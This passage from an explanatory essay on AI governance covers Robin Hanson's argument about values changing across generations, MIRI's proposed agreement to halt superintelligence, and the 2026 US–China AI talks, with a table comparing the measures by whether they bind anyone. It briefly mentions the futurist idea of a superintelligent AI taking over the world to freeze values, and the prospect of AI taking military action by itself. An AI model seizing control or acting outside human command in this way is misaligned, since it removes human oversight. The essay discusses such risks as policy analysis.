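People's values would also change during a long halt. Hanson doubted that anyone should try to prevent this. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argued that longer lives, faster social change and new ways to alter people's values would make generations disagree more. He counted AIs among our descendants and saw the fear that they would abandon our values as an extreme form of the old complaint about the young.

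According to Hanson, some futurists wanted a superintelligent computer to take over the world and keep values from changing. He compared them to people around 1900 who believed that large organisations had become able to run whole societies, and whose support helped to produce totalitarian states. He thought "we are just not up to the level of coordination required" to usefully control how values change between generations. Even if we were, he wasn't sure that the benefits would outweigh the substantial drawbacks.

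Readers objected that Hanson had treated AI as just another generation. He answered that being made of metal can't be what worries people, and that the feared AI differs from other descendants mainly in how fast it grows and how easily its values change. But those differences could be enough to justify treating AI differently, because parents can argue with their children over decades, and no single child can overpower everyone else in the meantime.

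Hanson's argument is strongest against a permanent regime that tries to keep everyone's values the same. MIRI's agreement would limit only chips, training and some research, leaving people free to change their minds about everything else. Countries have managed narrower agreements of this kind, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the longer a halt has to last, the more Hanson's doubts apply, because each new generation would have to keep caring about a danger it had never seen. A permanent ban would have to preserve at least one value, the willingness to go without superintelligence, for as long as anyone could build it.

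### What governments have agreed

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no political will for their agreement. They pointed to a nonbinding petition from late that year, in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter regulation in the weeks before the announcement. The next exchange was due by November.

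On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the talks to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He also warned that their interests would not always coincide.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI,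 while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Most of these measures are promises, and the binding ones don't stop anyone from training a more powerful AI.

| Measure | Binding? | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| US–China talks and incident channel | A pledge by both governments | Nothing; the two sides share information |
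| Human involvement in military decisions | A pledge, as Bessent described it | Military use of AI, but not its development |
| US export controls on AI chips | Binding on companies that sell them | Which chips China can buy |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule for new models | The company's own policy | Using a new model to make later ones more capable |
| MIRI's draft agreement | A proposal that no government has adopted | Training, chips and research |

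The European Union's AI Act is also binding, and it extends legal protection to whistleblowers. But it governs AI in the EU's own market and doesn't ban large training runs.

US export controls use some of the same tools as MIRI's plan, but for a different purpose. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to keep chips away from countries outside an agreement. The United States now restricts sales to China, the partner it would need most, and tightened those restrictions days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. The controls may slow Chinese AI for a while, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip factories, which would be harder for others to monitor.

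The incident channel is closer to what MIRI's team proposed. Their paper includes a possible path to the full agreement, starting with joint declarations and secure communication between officials. Each country would then report annually to the other on where its data centres are and what its most important AI systems can do, and would give notice before very large training runs. The September statements contain no such commitments. A channel for reporting incidents could still help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but both could use it faithfully while still racing to build superintelligence.
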